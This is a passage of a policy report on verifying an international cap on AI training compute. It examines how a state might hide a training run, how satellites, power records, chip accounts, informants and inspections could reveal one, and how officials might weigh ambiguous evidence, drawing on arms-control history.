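The invented site would use about 245 gigawatt-hours a year, at a nearly constant rate. Most commercial buildings use much less power at night, so the site would stand out in a utility's records, but so would cryptocurrency mines, cold stores and factories that run around the clock. The US government has identified 137 cryptocurrency mines with a combined capacity of 10,275 MW, an average of 75 MW each. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centres above 10 MW worldwide, which is probably an undercount.

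Foreign officials need the utility's cooperation to see such records, and a cheating government could order the utility to falsify them. The government could also generate the power itself. Scher and Thiergart point out that the nuclear reactors on some aircraft carriers produce up to the low hundreds of megawatts, far more than this site needs. A gas or diesel generator would also work, though it needs regular fuel deliveries and produces hot exhaust.

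Suppliers' records can also help reveal a hidden data centre. Besides chips, a data centre needs transformers, chillers, generators and network switches, and the makers of this equipment know where they sent it. Baker and colleagues treat these records only as a supplement to stronger methods. A buyer could claim that the equipment is for a factory, and much of it would suit one.

Construction may offer the best chance of seeing the site from above. Most data centres take 18 to 30 months from concept to operation, at least nine times as long as the sixty-day run in the earlier example. Before the roof goes on, the foundations can show where the rows of chips will stand. Analysts can also search archived images after a tip, so they don't need to have been watching the site at the time. The state would avoid most of this exposure if it converted an existing factory.

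A state could also try to hide a training run on the seabed. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser, 2026) examines an underwater run on 100,000 H100-equivalents. It finds that satellites would probably not detect the heat from a working capsule except in shallow, calm water, and that listening for the capsule would be only slightly more effective. But few shipyards can build the pressure vessels, and perhaps 20 to 30 ships worldwide can lay the power cables. Other states could track most of those ships.

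Repairs are an even greater obstacle. Meta's Llama 3 training run on 16,384 H100s had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. At the same rate, a run on 20,000 chips would have nine or ten interruptions a day, and technicians often have to fix such faults by hand. Teague and colleagues therefore think that a state would more likely choose an underground site or a disguised building on land. Those sites would also need technicians nearby for the whole run, and any of them could reveal it.

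### Network traffic and intelligence services

A run at a single hidden site produces little outside traffic, because the chips exchange their results inside the building. The 17 trillion tokens of text in the earlier example of a 10^26 FLOP run take up about 70 terabytes, which someone could carry in on a few hard drives. Intercepting the site's internet traffic might therefore reveal nothing that distinguishes it from an ordinary office's encrypted traffic.

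Intercepted conversations between officials, suppliers and staff would reveal more. Intelligence services, which have decades of practice, can use signals intelligence against AI developers, data centres and chip producers, and recruit people who work there. Baker and colleagues expect these services to be effective even against a state that refuses all cooperation. The IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from national intelligence services rather than from its own inspectors.

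Baker and colleagues would leave spying to states, because an international agency that could spy would expose its members to new risks. Smaller members could rely on the United States and China to watch each other. But the smaller members would have to take much of the evidence on trust, because an intelligence service that reveals everything it knows may lose its sources. Spying can also miss a project if few people know about it and they avoid channels that foreigners can intercept.

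### Interviews and whistleblowers

Larger projects involve more people who could reveal them. The published papers on GPT-4, Llama 3 and Gemini list 287, 529 and 1,254 contributors respectively, and probably leave out most of the people who built and maintained the data centres. Baker and colleagues say that suppliers, guards, accountants, lawyers and the officials who gave the orders might also know of a hidden site.

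Potential whistleblowers first need a safe way to talk. Encrypted messages do not protect someone whose computer is compromised or whose office is under video surveillance. Baker and colleagues would therefore require the state to regularly send relevant employees to a nearby building guarded by the verifiers. If every visit lasts the same amount of time, the employer cannot tell from its length who reported something.

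Employees can provide useful evidence without knowing about a violation. During the visit, they could use a computer that both sides supervise, with the screen hidden from the supervisors, to read their employer's declarations about their own work. An engineer who reads that a group of chips served customers in March but remembers delivering them to another site in February could report the contradiction. To protect commercial secrets, the two sides would agree beforehand on which questions the verifiers may ask.

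Rewards and offers of asylum would encourage whistleblowers to come forward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates financial markets, awarded whistleblowers about $600 million in 2023. Because money also motivates false accusations, Baker and colleagues suggest paying only when other evidence confirms the report.

Interviews can also catch people who do not intend to reveal anything. Verifiers could question several employees separately about the same work and compare their answers. But well-prepared liars may give consistent answers, and honest employees may contradict each other because they misremember. Better lie detectors would help, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing them because governments could abuse them.

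The obvious difficulty with this scheme is that the state will leave a hidden project's staff off the list of employees who visit. Verifiers could compare the list with scientific publications and social media, and ask about any well-known specialist who is missing. Other employees might notice the omission too. But the state could choose a small group of loyal people, watch them closely and tell everyone else only what they need for their own task.

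The formula for repeating random segments also shows how such compartmentalisation affects the chance of at least one report, which the table gives. In this case, n is the number of people who know enough to recognise the violation, and p is the chance that each of them independently reports it.

| People who know enough | If each has a 0.1% chance of reporting | If each has a 1% chance |
|---|---|---|
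| 50 | 5% | 39% |
| 300 | 26% | 95% |
| 1,000 | 63% | over 99.9% |

The number of people who understand the project therefore matters more than the number who work on it. The Manhattan Project employed more than 100,000 people, most of whom did not know they were helping to build an atomic bomb, and the American public learned of it only after the bombing of Hiroshima. But Soviet intelligence had sources at Los Alamos during the war. A determined rival can evidently discover a large project that stays hidden from the public for years.

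Baker and colleagues are unsure whether any incentives would overcome a major state's efforts to ensure loyalty. They also expect AI to reduce the number of engineers a project needs. Construction and repair workers will be harder to replace, but they can also most easily do their work without knowing what the chips compute.

### Runs divided among many sites

A state could also split a training run across several sites instead of using one large one. In distributed training, the chips do not all have to exchange results after every adjustment to the model. Each site trains its own copy of the model for a while, then the sites exchange compressed summaries of their changes and average them. *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026) explains that in theory this can work over connections thousands of times slower than those inside a data centre. But the copies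 drift apart between exchanges, so averaging them wastes some of the work, usually more as the number of sites grows.

Covenant-72B, a 72-billion-parameter model, is a public example of distributed training from 2026. Its chips spent 94.5 percent of the time computing, so slow connections hardly delayed them. A model of this size reaches the MIRI draft's cap of 10^24 FLOP after training on about 2.3 trillion tokens. Frontier runs are much larger, and evidence about distributed training at that scale comes from simulation.

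Rahman, who works at MIRI, built a simulator that extrapolates from published experiments. In the simulator, if every site stays within the MIRI draft's limit of 16 H100-equivalents for unregistered clusters, the hardware to exceed 10^24 FLOP within two years would cost about $1.6 million. The hardware would cost $31 million for 10^25 FLOP and $3.8 billion for 10^26 FLOP. The 10^26 FLOP model would be only about as good as one from a well-designed ordinary run of 2 × 10^25 FLOP, partly because each small site has too little memory for a large model.

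Sixteen H100s draw about 22 kW, roughly as much as ten electric kettles, so neither satellites nor power records would identify a site that size. Network monitoring is more useful when a run is divided, because the sites have to communicate, but the evader can disguise the traffic. Even when officials find one site, they may not be able to prove it is part of a larger run.

MIRI nevertheless believes that such a network would probably not stay secret. *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) amends MIRI's draft so that owners must also register any cluster with more memory than 16 H100s. This would nearly double the cost of secretly training a frontier-scale model and require five times as many sites. Tens of thousands of sites would then need technicians, any of whom might talk. Few chips would be unaccounted for, and a challenge inspection of one site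 might lead inspectors to the others.

This argument is convincing for a frontier-scale run, but much weaker for a run just above MIRI's cap. In Rahman's results, a handful of small sites could pass 10^24 FLOP. Even five times as many sites would need only a few trusted technicians, and so few chips would fall within the margin of error of any national chip accounting. MIRI's measures against distributed training are least likely to work with a cap that low.

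Who is cheating also matters. In Rahman's scenario, a developer evades a governing body that monitors power, water and internet traffic and inspects suspicious buildings. If the government is cheating, it controls the utilities and network operators that would supply this evidence, and it can vet the technicians. It also does not need to stay below 16 chips per site, because it has already decided to break the registration rule.

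If the invented state divided its chips among twenty sites of 1,000 each, every site would draw about 1.4 MW and have about as much cooling as a hospital or a large office. Each would be well below the size that satellites reliably find. The state would lose some efficiency and need people and network links at twenty sites instead of one, but twenty is far fewer than the tens of thousands of sites in MIRI's argument. The total number of missing chips would be the same, so the accusers would depend much more on chip accounts and informants than on images.

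### How the sources combine

Even a mediocre source is useful if its failures have nothing to do with the failures of the others. If three independent sources each detect half of all hidden sites, the chance that all three miss a site is

0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, or one in eight.

Real sources tend to fail together, because a careful state hides from all of them. Suppose each source finds only 20 percent of well-hidden sites but 80 percent of badly hidden ones, and half of all hidden sites fall into each group. Each source still detects half of the sites overall, but together the sources miss many more than they would if their failures were independent.

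| Number of sources | Sites missed if sources are independent | Sites missed if half the sites are well hidden |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 25% | 34% |
| 3 | 13% | 26% |
| 5 | 3% | 16% |

Optical images, infrared images and power records are likely to fail together, since all three depend on a site using a large amount of power in one place, while chip accounts and whistleblowers do not depend on this. In the example, two related sources miss 34 percent of sites. A third related source reduces this to 26 percent, but an unrelated source that also detects half of all sites reduces it to 17 percent. A government that already has good satellites would therefore probably gain more from informants than from sharper images.

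Hiding a project from one source of evidence can expose it to another. Baker and colleagues mention that a state building an underwater data centre might have to hire one of the few companies with experience in such work, whose employees could report it. Digging an underground hall or dividing a run among many sites also involves more people. How much this helps verifiers depends on whether those people understand what they are working on.

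Experts differ on how large a site a state could hide. Scher and colleagues consider data centres above 100,000 H100-equivalents hard to hide, but say that showing a state has no secret project on undeclared chips is a significant challenge. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody can rule out deliberately hidden sites of between 10,000 and 100,000. The invented state's 20,000 chips are near the lower end of that range, so its rivals might find them but could not be sure of doing so.

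The 50 percent in these calculations is an assumption, since nobody has published detection rates for sites that a government is trying to hide. States could estimate these rates by having one team disguise real sites of various sizes while other teams search for them, each using a single kind of evidence. Comparing the sites each team missed would also show how often different kinds of evidence fail on the same site.

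## Weighing ambiguous evidence

Suppose the search finds a gap of about 20,000 H100-equivalents in the invented state's chip accounts. Satellite images show large new cooling towers beside a former textile mill, and infrared images show the mill giving off heat day and night. Nobody outside the state has seen chips there. The other members have to judge how likely a hidden training run is, and whether that likelihood is high enough to declare that the state broke the agreement.

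Governments can give these two jobs to different bodies. In the United States, intelligence agencies supply the facts for the annual report on compliance with arms control agreements, and the State Department prepares the report with the agreement of the Director of National Intelligence (U.S. State Department, 2025).

### Facts, rules, intent and significance

Members can disagree about four things, and better monitoring mainly helps them agree on what happened. The mill might house a bitcoin mine, or chips that only run models for users rather than train them. A sharper image or an informant could settle that.

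The parties may also agree on what happened but disagree about whether a rule covers it. If chips at one site generate attempts for reinforcement learning at another, and the agreement does not specify how to count such work, even a perfect recording of every calculation would not settle the question. Disputes over facts and disputes over rules were both common in the Cold War. In 1987 the Reagan administration accused the Soviet Union of twelve violations or likely violations, and the Arms Control Association, an American group that favours such treaties, answered each charge. *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* (O'Neill, 1991) compared the two documents and found that six of the disputes concerned the facts, two the wording of a treaty, and two both.

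Even if members agree on the facts and the rule, they may not know whether the state meant to break it. A working paper of the Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms control specialists, mentions mistakes by field commanders who do not know an agreement in detail. Subordinates can also disobey orders. *Technology and politics*, a chapter of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute's study of verification, describes CIA researchers who kept samples of biological toxins after President Nixon had ordered their destruction. Disguising a data centre as a mill would be deliberate, but a company or a provincial government might do so without telling the national government.

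Finally, even a proven, deliberate violation may have no military significance. *Presidential Report to the Congress* (Hafemeister, 2005) considers the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk a clear violation of the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, but not a militarily significant one. A hidden training run might likewise produce a model no better than those anyone can download.

### From signs to a probability

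Bayes' rule, a formula from probability theory, can help with the question of what happened. It combines what an assessor believed before seeing the evidence with how much better the evidence fits guilt than innocence. Suppose analysts estimate that signs like those at the mill would appear in 60 percent of cases with a hidden run and in 6 percent of cases without one. Both figures are invented. If p is the assessor's belief beforehand, the belief afterwards is

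0.60 × p / (0.60 × p + 0.06 × (1 − p))

An assessor who initially put the chance that a state was hiding a training run at 5 percent can picture 1,000 states in the same position. Fifty of them are hiding a run, and 30 of those show the signs. Of the 950 that are not hiding one, 57 also show the signs. So 30 of the 87 states that show the signs, or about 34 percent, are hiding a run.

| Belief beforehand | If the signs do not appear | If they appear | If equally strong, independent evidence follows |
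|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.4% | 9% | 50% |
| 5% | 2% | 34% | 84% |
| 20% | 10% | 71% | 96% |

After seeing the same signs, the three assessors put the probability of a hidden run at 9, 34 and 71 percent, and none of them has made a mistake. The signs are ten times as likely with a hidden run as without one, so each assessor's odds rise tenfold, but from different starting points. O'Neill points out that a prior belief may reflect real experience of the other state's goals and politics rather than mere stubbornness. More evidence brings the assessors' estimates closer together if it is independent of the first signs.

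The result depends heavily on the 6 percent, which is also the harder figure to estimate, because analysts would have to know how often innocent states produce evidence like this. The middle assessor would end at 51 percent if the true figure were 3 percent, and at 21 percent if it were 12 percent. Experts with the same data can disagree for this sort of reason. Hafemeister recalls that in 1987 six American agencies split three to three over whether Soviet nuclear tests had probably exceeded a treaty limit, because they disagreed about one correction for the geology of the test sites.

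The evidence also passes through an organisation before it reaches a minister. According to SIPRI, junior analysts tend to report too much, because the consequences for them of missing a signal would be severe, while more senior staff tend to pass on whatever fits the leaders' views. A minister who then applies Bayes' rule is applying it to a biased selection of the evidence. An agency can set up an internal group to argue the opposite case, although political pressure may corrupt that group too.

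### False alarms across many sites

The mill looks less suspicious if it attracted attention only because analysts were checking hundreds of buildings. Scher and Thiergart cite an estimate of about 500 data centres worldwide above 10 MW. Suppose all 500 are innocent and a check has a 1 percent chance of wrongly flagging each of them. Members should then expect

500 × 0.01 = 5 false alarms,

and the chance of at least one is 1 − 0.99^500, or 99 percent. If there were also one guilty site, and the check had a 96 percent chance of flagging it, only about one alarm in six would be genuine.

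To keep the chance of any false alarm below 5 percent, members would need a false alarm rate of about one in 10,000 per site. They could get closer to this by requiring stronger evidence before raising an alarm, but they would then miss more hidden runs. A detection rate alone is therefore a poor measure of a monitoring system. In 1979 American intelligence agencies rated verification as "high confidence" if it had at least a 90 percent chance of detecting a violation. O'Neill objects that anyone can reach 100 percent by always declaring a violation, so a rating has to include the false alarm rate too.

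To study a proposed power meter, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, simulated the electricity use of whole data centres. During training, chips draw more power while they compute and less while they exchange results, in a cycle that lasts about a second. When the simulated operator made no attempt to hide this rhythm, a program detected at least 96 percent of training runs from five minutes of readings, with false alarms in 1 percent of honest five-minute periods. A day has 288 such periods, so an honest site would set off nearly three false alarms a day, and 500 honest sites would set off more than 1,400.

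Kimpson and colleagues therefore also judge the record as a whole. Their program turns each five-minute reading into a number that averages no more than one at an honest site. It multiplies these numbers as they come in and raises an alarm only when the product passes 1,000. In theory, an honest site has at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of setting off this alarm, however long the meter runs. In the simulation, 3 of 2,000 honest sites did so within a day. At a rate of one in a thousand, the chance of any false alarm among 500 sites falls from 99 to 39 percent.

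The theory assumes that errors in different periods are independent, but some innocent causes persist from one period to the next. Servers that evaluate models in bulk, or that only process users' prompts, may show the same pattern of activity as training. They could set off the alarm day after day, and longer observation would make the verifiers more confident in the wrong conclusion. Someone would have to find out what such a site was running to clear it.

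### Why better monitoring can leave more doubt

O'Neill, who taught at York University in Canada, used game theory to show that it can be a mistake to make verification as unambiguous as possible, which is what officials in the Reagan administration wanted.

In O'Neill's model, an inspectee decides whether to cheat, an imperfect indicator reads "guilty" or "innocent", and an observer then decides whether to accuse. In his main example, the observer values an intact, honest agreement at 1, any accusation at 0 and an unpunished violation at −1. The inspectee gets 0 for complying, −1 for cheating and being accused, and between 0 and 1 for cheating successfully. The observer does not know this last value and considers every number in the range equally likely. Each side chooses its best strategy given what it expects of the other. O'Neill then replaces the indicator with a better one.

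| | Original indicator | Improved indicator |
|---|---|---|
| Reads "guilty" after a violation | 30% | 76% |
| Reads "guilty" without a violation | 20% | 10% |
| Chance that the inspectee cheats | 53% | 12% |
| Observer's belief in a violation after "guilty" | 63% | 50% |
| Observer's belief in a violation after "innocent" | 50% | 3% |

The improved indicator produces fewer false positives and fewer false negatives, but a "guilty" reading now leaves the observer less sure that the inspectee cheated. The inspectee knows about the improvement and cheats much less often, so a larger share of "guilty" readings are mistakes. The observer is still better off, because there is less cheating and an "innocent" reading is now convincing.

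The result depends on how strongly the better indicator deters cheating. A "guilty" reading from the improved indicator multiplies the odds of a violation by 7.6, about five times as much as a reading from the original. But the odds that the inspectee cheats have fallen almost ninefold, which more than offsets the stronger evidence. If the inspectee still cheated 53 percent of the time, the same reading would leave the observer 90 percent sure of a violation.

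In the invented case, suppose better satellites raised the chance of seeing the signs from 60 to 90 percent when a state is hiding a run, and lowered it from 6 to 3 percent when it is not. After seeing the signs, the assessor who began with a 20 percent belief in a hidden run would end at 88 percent, up from 71. The assessor would end below 71 percent only if the better satellites had also lowered the starting belief to less than about 8 percent.

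A fall this large is reasonable only if the satellites could have deterred the state, which means it knew about them before it equipped the mill and feared the consequences of getting caught. Critics of Cold War treaties doubted that the Soviet Union feared getting caught. *The Verification Issue*, published by the Heritage Foundation, a conservative American think tank, argues that the prospect of detection had failed to deter Soviet violations. For an assessor who thinks the same of the invented state, better monitoring only makes the evidence stronger.

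Better monitoring can slightly increase cheating. In another of O'Neill's examples, halving the indicator's false alarm rate gives the observer reason to accuse more cautiously. The chance of cheating rises from 12.5 to 14.3 percent, but both sides prefer the new indicator because it leads to far fewer false accusations.

### Standards of proof

Certainty is too strict a standard for judging ambiguous evidence. "Total certainty is unobtainable", in the words of the preface to Krass's book on verification for SIPRI. If members had to be certain before accusing or clearing anyone, they would almost never accuse a careful cheat. They could also clear hardly anyone, because a search cannot rule out every hidden site, as Koopmanschap and Barten concluded.

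Preponderance, a standard from civil courts, requires only that a violation be more likely than not. The assessor who estimated 71 percent would find against the invented state, and the other two would not. If members made ten findings under this standard, each at 60 percent confidence, they should expect about four to be wrong. How sure a state wants to be before it acts will also depend on what it could lose from a false accusation or a missed violation.

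American officials judged nuclear treaties by a standard called effective verification. It applies to a monitoring system as a whole, so it cannot replace a standard of proof for a particular case. Hafemeister quotes the definition that the diplomat Paul Nitze gave the Senate, under which the United States should be able to detect any militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively and thereby deny the other side the benefit". A monitoring system can meet this definition and still miss small violations. An article in The Foreign Service Journal (2009) adds that a treaty must suit a country's needs, given the other parties' past compliance and the consequences of a violation. A country that distrusts its partners would therefore require better monitoring.

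In 1992 Secretary of State James Baker extended the definition to patterns of marginal violations that pose no immediate risk. Officials can easily miss such patterns if they judge each incident alone. Suppose a state is involved in ten incidents, each with a 20 percent chance of being a real violation. No single incident meets the preponderance standard, but if the incidents are independent, the chance that at least one is a real violation is 89 percent.

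Officials also disagree about what counts as militarily significant. The Heritage Foundation called Soviet missile-tracking radars militarily significant, while Hafemeister said the one at Krasnoyarsk was not. According to SIPRI, even a single extra missile can be politically significant because it raises doubts about a state's intentions. To avoid such disputes during a crisis, AI negotiators will have to agree on numerical thresholds beforehand.

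### "Significant" and "in time" for a training run

The IAEA's safeguards offer a model. In 1977 an advisory group proposed numbers for how much nuclear material is significant, how quickly inspectors should detect its loss, how likely they should be to detect it, and how often they may raise a false alarm. According to the Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Adequacy of IAEA's Safeguards for Achieving Timely Detection*, the agency accepted these as provisional guidelines for planning inspections, not as requirements.

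The significant amount of plutonium is roughly what is needed for one bomb. Nobody knows of a comparable amount of computation at which a model becomes dangerous. Any such figure would have to be lowered as algorithms improved, as would a cap on training.

Members could instead compare a hidden run with what everyone else may lawfully train. SIPRI's working hypothesis, that more militarily significant violations are harder to keep secret, is less convincing under a strict cap on training than it was for the superpowers. They had so many weapons that a cheat would have needed a very large hidden force to gain an advantage. If everyone else stops at 10^24 FLOP, the invented state can train a model with a hundred times as much compute in 145 days, using chips in a single building.

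What counts as "in time" depends on how fast the hidden chips work:

largest run completed before the response = FLOP per day × days needed to notice, confirm and respond

If the other members need 60 days to notice the run and another 30 to confirm it and respond, the hypothetical state, training at 7 × 10^23 FLOP a day, can finish a run of about 6 × 10^25 FLOP in those 90 days. The members could therefore respond before a run of 10^26 FLOP finished, but not before one of 10^25 FLOP did.

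A late response to a training run may achieve very little. A finished model is a file, and inspectors could hardly confirm that the state had deleted every copy. The Soviet Union, by contrast, could give up its radar at Krasnoyarsk, and plans were made to turn the site into a furniture factory. Even a half-trained model may be useful, so the state may start to benefit before the run ends.

Members can gain time by acting on preparations for a training run. Even in a converted mill, workers have to install cooling towers, transformers and thousands of chips before training can start. If keeping undeclared chips is itself a violation, the other members can respond while this work is under way. Small runs take only hours, so members may have no other chance to respond to them.

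### Acting on an inconclusive finding

Many cases will probably leave officials, like the middle assessor, with a suspicion they can't ignore but too little evidence to justify a finding. Baker and colleagues list options for this situation, from mild to severe. Verifiers can begin by asking for clarification, which may resolve simple issues. They can then focus on the suspicious site, company or employees, with more interviews, random checks, analysts or satellite time than they could sustain everywhere. This extra scrutiny also burdens the state, which gives it a reason to keep its records in order. The IAEA sometimes responds to unclear findings similarly, by having a plant's nuclear material counted again.

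If doubts remain, verifiers can ask for more intrusive checks. A test that normally shows only whether a state complied could release more detail. People could also read declarations that normally only programs examine, starting with the state's own employees. Eventually, foreign inspectors might read the state's code, which would expose its secrets.

A focused investigation reduces ambiguity on average, but some results can increase it, although Baker and colleagues expect any result to resolve at least part of it. If an innocent state gives a satisfactory explanation 80 percent of the time and a guilty one does so 20 percent of the time, a satisfactory explanation would lower the middle assessor's estimate of the probability of guilt from 34 to 12 percent, and a poor one would raise it to 68 percent. But a poor explanation would raise the most trusting assessor's estimate from 9 to 29 percent,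 which is closer to an even chance.

In extreme cases, verifiers could demand that the state switch off some or all of its AI clusters while they investigate. This would assure them that no violation was continuing on declared chips, but it could be very expensive for an innocent state. It would also do little about the mill, where the state denies having any chips.

Baker and colleagues also suggest imposing part of a penalty, or the full penalty with some probability, to stop a state from carrying out a significant violation through a series of ambiguous ones. SIPRI quotes a critic who accused the Soviet Union of this strategy, with violations that left "just enough ambiguity" for Washington to explain them away. Small penalties would make this strategy less attractive, but members who imposed one whenever they were 34 percent sure would punish an innocent state about two times in three.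 Members should therefore choose penalties they can reverse, such as a temporary halt to chip deliveries.

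## Consulting, publishing and inspecting

A member that puts the chance of a hidden run at the mill at 34 percent has reason to investigate, but it has no finding that other members would accept. It can ask the invented state about the mill privately, consult it through a standing commission, request data, demand an inspection, or refer the case to a body that can rule on it. The later steps usually produce stronger evidence, but they take longer and require the member to reveal more of what it knows.

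### Choices at each step

Asking the state privately does little harm. If the mill houses a bitcoin mine, the state can arrange a visit and settle the matter within a week. If a company has broken the rules without the government's knowledge, the government can correct the violation without public embarrassment. But asking also warns a guilty state, which may move the chips or prepare a cover story, so the accusers should collect images and purchase records first.

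In a standing commission, officials from both sides meet regularly under agreed rules, and raising a doubt is routine. The accusers must decide whether to involve other members. A larger audience puts more pressure on the accused state but makes it harder for its leaders to back down.

Narrow data requests work best. An innocent state can easily say who bought the cooling towers and what they cool, and the accusers can compare the answer with the manufacturer's records. A demand for all the site's computing logs would expose far more, and the accusers would have little to check the logs against.

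An inspection can show whether the chips are there, but if inspectors find an empty hall, other members will take the accuser's next charge less seriously. Referral can turn the evidence into a common finding if the accusers share enough of it to persuade governments that have no satellites. The outcome also depends on who votes, because an accused member of the council in the MIRI draft could block the finding.

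Members need not take these steps in order, and an agreement should let them skip some when time is short.

### The Standing Consultative Commission

The United States and the Soviet Union created the Standing Consultative Commission in 1972, under the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty. Each government appointed a commissioner and a deputy. The commission met in Geneva at least twice a year, and either side could call an extra session. The proceedings stayed private unless both commissioners agreed to publish them. The governments could use the commission to discuss ambiguous situations and voluntarily exchange information, but it had no inspectors and could not rule against either side.

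It had some success in the 1970s. In 1973 American officials asked about new Soviet silos that might have held extra missiles. The Soviet side explained that they were launch control centres, and the Americans eventually accepted this. In 1975 the United States objected that the Soviet Union seemed to be using an air defence radar to track ballistic missiles during tests, and the activity soon stopped. Soviet officials complained about shelters that hid work on American missile silos from satellites, and the United States made the shelters smaller. In all three cases the side that complained could check the result with its own satellites or sensors, and the other side gave up little by explaining or changing what it did.

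The Krasnoyarsk radar was a harder case. American satellites found it in 1983, and Soviet officials maintained it was for tracking spacecraft. The Soviet government admitted the violation only in 1989, after a change of leadership. Private talks could not make it abandon a large, deliberate investment.

A similar commission for AI could settle how to count reinforcement learning that a state splits between two sites, or whether a late declaration was a mistake. It would be less useful for the mill, because satellites, which could confirm that a radar had stopped operating, cannot confirm an assurance that chips are only serving users.

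### Challenge inspection in the Chemical Weapons Convention

The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, provides for both consultation and inspection. A member that doubts another's compliance can ask the Executive Council, a body of 41 member states, to help clarify the situation. If the doubt remains after 60 days, or the member considers the matter urgent, the member can request a special session of all the members. It can also demand a challenge inspection without waiting for either.

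Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, the accused state has no right to refuse an inspection. Only the convention's council can stop it, and it has 12 hours to do so. Three-quarters of its members, or 31 states, must agree that the request is frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the convention's scope. The accuser and the accused do not vote. Under the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which is not in force, an inspection can go ahead only if at least 30 of the 51 council members approve it. The difference matters when many governments prefer not to take sides. If the chemical weapons council had to approve inspections by a two-thirds majority, 14 members could prevent one just by abstaining.

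The state receives at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors reach its border. It must give them access to the site within 108 hours of their arrival, and they may stay for 84 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. The procedure can therefore take 204 hours, or eight and a half days, from notice to departure. Preparing a team takes less time than this. According to the International Peace Institute (2017), the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), which carries out the convention, can send investigators to examine an alleged attack in under 24 hours.

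Inspectors then work under managed access. The state may remove sensitive papers, cover equipment, log off computers, and limit inspectors to a sample of rooms that they choose. It must make every reasonable effort to show by other means that whatever it has covered is unrelated to chemical weapons.

In a data centre, logging off the computers could remove the evidence that inspectors came for. But if keeping undeclared chips is a violation, inspectors can count them with the power off. The invented state's 20,000 chips would fill 2,500 servers with eight chips each. Ten inspectors working separately, at five minutes per server, would finish in about 21 hours.

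The state could try to empty the building before the inspection. Under the chemical weapons rules, it has up to 12 hours after the inspectors arrive in the country to start recording vehicles leaving the site, so it could have about a day to move equipment out unrecorded. The servers weigh about 325 tonnes in total, at about 130 kg each. Moving them that quickly would interrupt the run and might be visible from above, and the transformers and cooling towers would remain. An AI agreement should still shorten this interval.

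No challenge inspection is publicly known to have taken place. Syria was an obvious candidate in 2018, but the United States and its allies bombed Syrian sites a week after a chemical attack in Douma on 7 April. *Requesting a Challenge Inspection Against Syria Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (2019) argues that they should have requested an inspection instead, and questions their choice of one target. Governments probably hesitate to request inspections because finding nothing would embarrass them, and because the accused state might demand an inspection in return.

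The members eventually reached a finding about Syria by another route. An OPCW team found reasonable grounds to believe that Syrian government forces had carried out several chemical attacks in March 2017. It was the first time the organisation's staff had formally charged a member with using chemical weapons, according to *Syria stands formally accused of violating the Chemical Weapons Convention*. The council needed 28 votes to endorse a decision on the matter and got 29, with 3 against and 9 abstentions. The vote came in July 2020, more than three years after the attacks, partly because members first had to agree to create a team that could name the perpetrators.

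### Why innocent states refuse inspectors

A state may refuse access even when it has nothing forbidden to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019), in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, explain this with a model of two states, one of which may secretly arm while the other watches. The watching state offers a reward for restraint and withdraws it if it discovers cheating. Leaving out the discount for future gains, the other state will comply if

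(λ + τ(1 − λ)) × S ≥ λ × G − k

Here λ is the chance that an attempt to arm succeeds in a given period, and τ is the chance that the watching state detects an attempt that has not yet succeeded. S is the most the watching state can offer as a reward, k is the cost of the attempt, and G is the gain from success compared with being caught and punished. The left side is the expected loss from cheating, and the right side is the expected gain.

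If λ is 0.2, S is 10, G is 30 and k is 1, the expected gain is 5 and monitoring must detect at least 37.5 percent of attempts. The model assumes that everyone notices a successful attempt at once, which is doubtful for a hidden training run because the state can keep the finished AI model secret. If success were as hard to detect as a failed attempt, the required rate would rise to 50 percent. The model also leaves out false alarms, such as an innocent state coming under suspicion because of its cooling towers.

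Monitoring must also be safe for the state that admits it. Inspectors may learn where a base is vulnerable, and a rival with that knowledge may prefer attacking or arming to keeping the agreement. Suppose the watching state needs a detection rate of 37.5 percent, but any access that gives more than 30 percent would expose too much about the other state. Then no level of access suits both. Coe and Vaynman show that if inspections revealed only whether a state was complying, the two states could always find an acceptable level, however tempting it was to cheat.

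Their most striking example is Iraq, which had suspended its weapons programmes by 1996 but went on obstructing inspections, especially at Saddam Hussein's palaces and at the security office that had concealed the weapons. That office also protected Saddam, whom the United States was trying to help overthrow, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. American officials took the obstruction as evidence of hidden weapons, and this misunderstanding contributed to the 2003 war. If inspectors are refused entry to the mill, officials should therefore consider what else the building might contain.

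A weak state can fear exposure as much as a strong one. Between the world wars, Britain opposed inspections of land and air forces partly because they would have shown how low its stocks had fallen. Inspections might therefore have led France to doubt Britain's promise to help defend it. Limits on battleships were easier to agree on because spies and newspapers could follow their construction without inspectors.

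The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 shows how negotiators can reduce the risk. The United States first proposed inspections anywhere at any time, then realised that it could not accept them itself. It later proposed access to a single missile factory, where a sensor would show whether a departing missile was a banned type without revealing technical details of permitted ones. Both governments judged this sufficient, although inspectors could miss some violations.

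Coe and Vaynman suggest that a third party could do the inspecting and report only whether a state complied. Both sides would have to trust the third party, and Iraq had good reason not to. Political timing may matter too. In a later book, Vaynman argues that domestic upheaval, such as a change of leader, can make agreements possible. Rivals that had relied on informal understandings may then sign lightly monitored agreements as a hedge, while rivals that had expected deception may risk an agreement with intensive verification.

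### Where AI computing fits

How much access a state must grant inspectors, and how much it reveals by doing so, depends partly on the technology. In *Dual Use Deception*, Vaynman and Volpe describe technologies by two properties. Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell military from civilian use. It depends on the technology's physical appearance, how developers build it, where they deploy it, and how fast an owner can convert it from one use to the other. Integration is how widely armed forces and the economy use the technology. If integration is high, an inspector who checks one use is likely to learn about many others.

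They applied these measures to 24 weapons technologies. Some of these changed over time, so the dataset contains 29 cases.

| Military use is | Integration | Cases | Cases with an agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy to distinguish | Low | 2 | 2 |
| Hard to distinguish | Low | 6 | 3 |
| Easy to distinguish | High | 16 | 16 |
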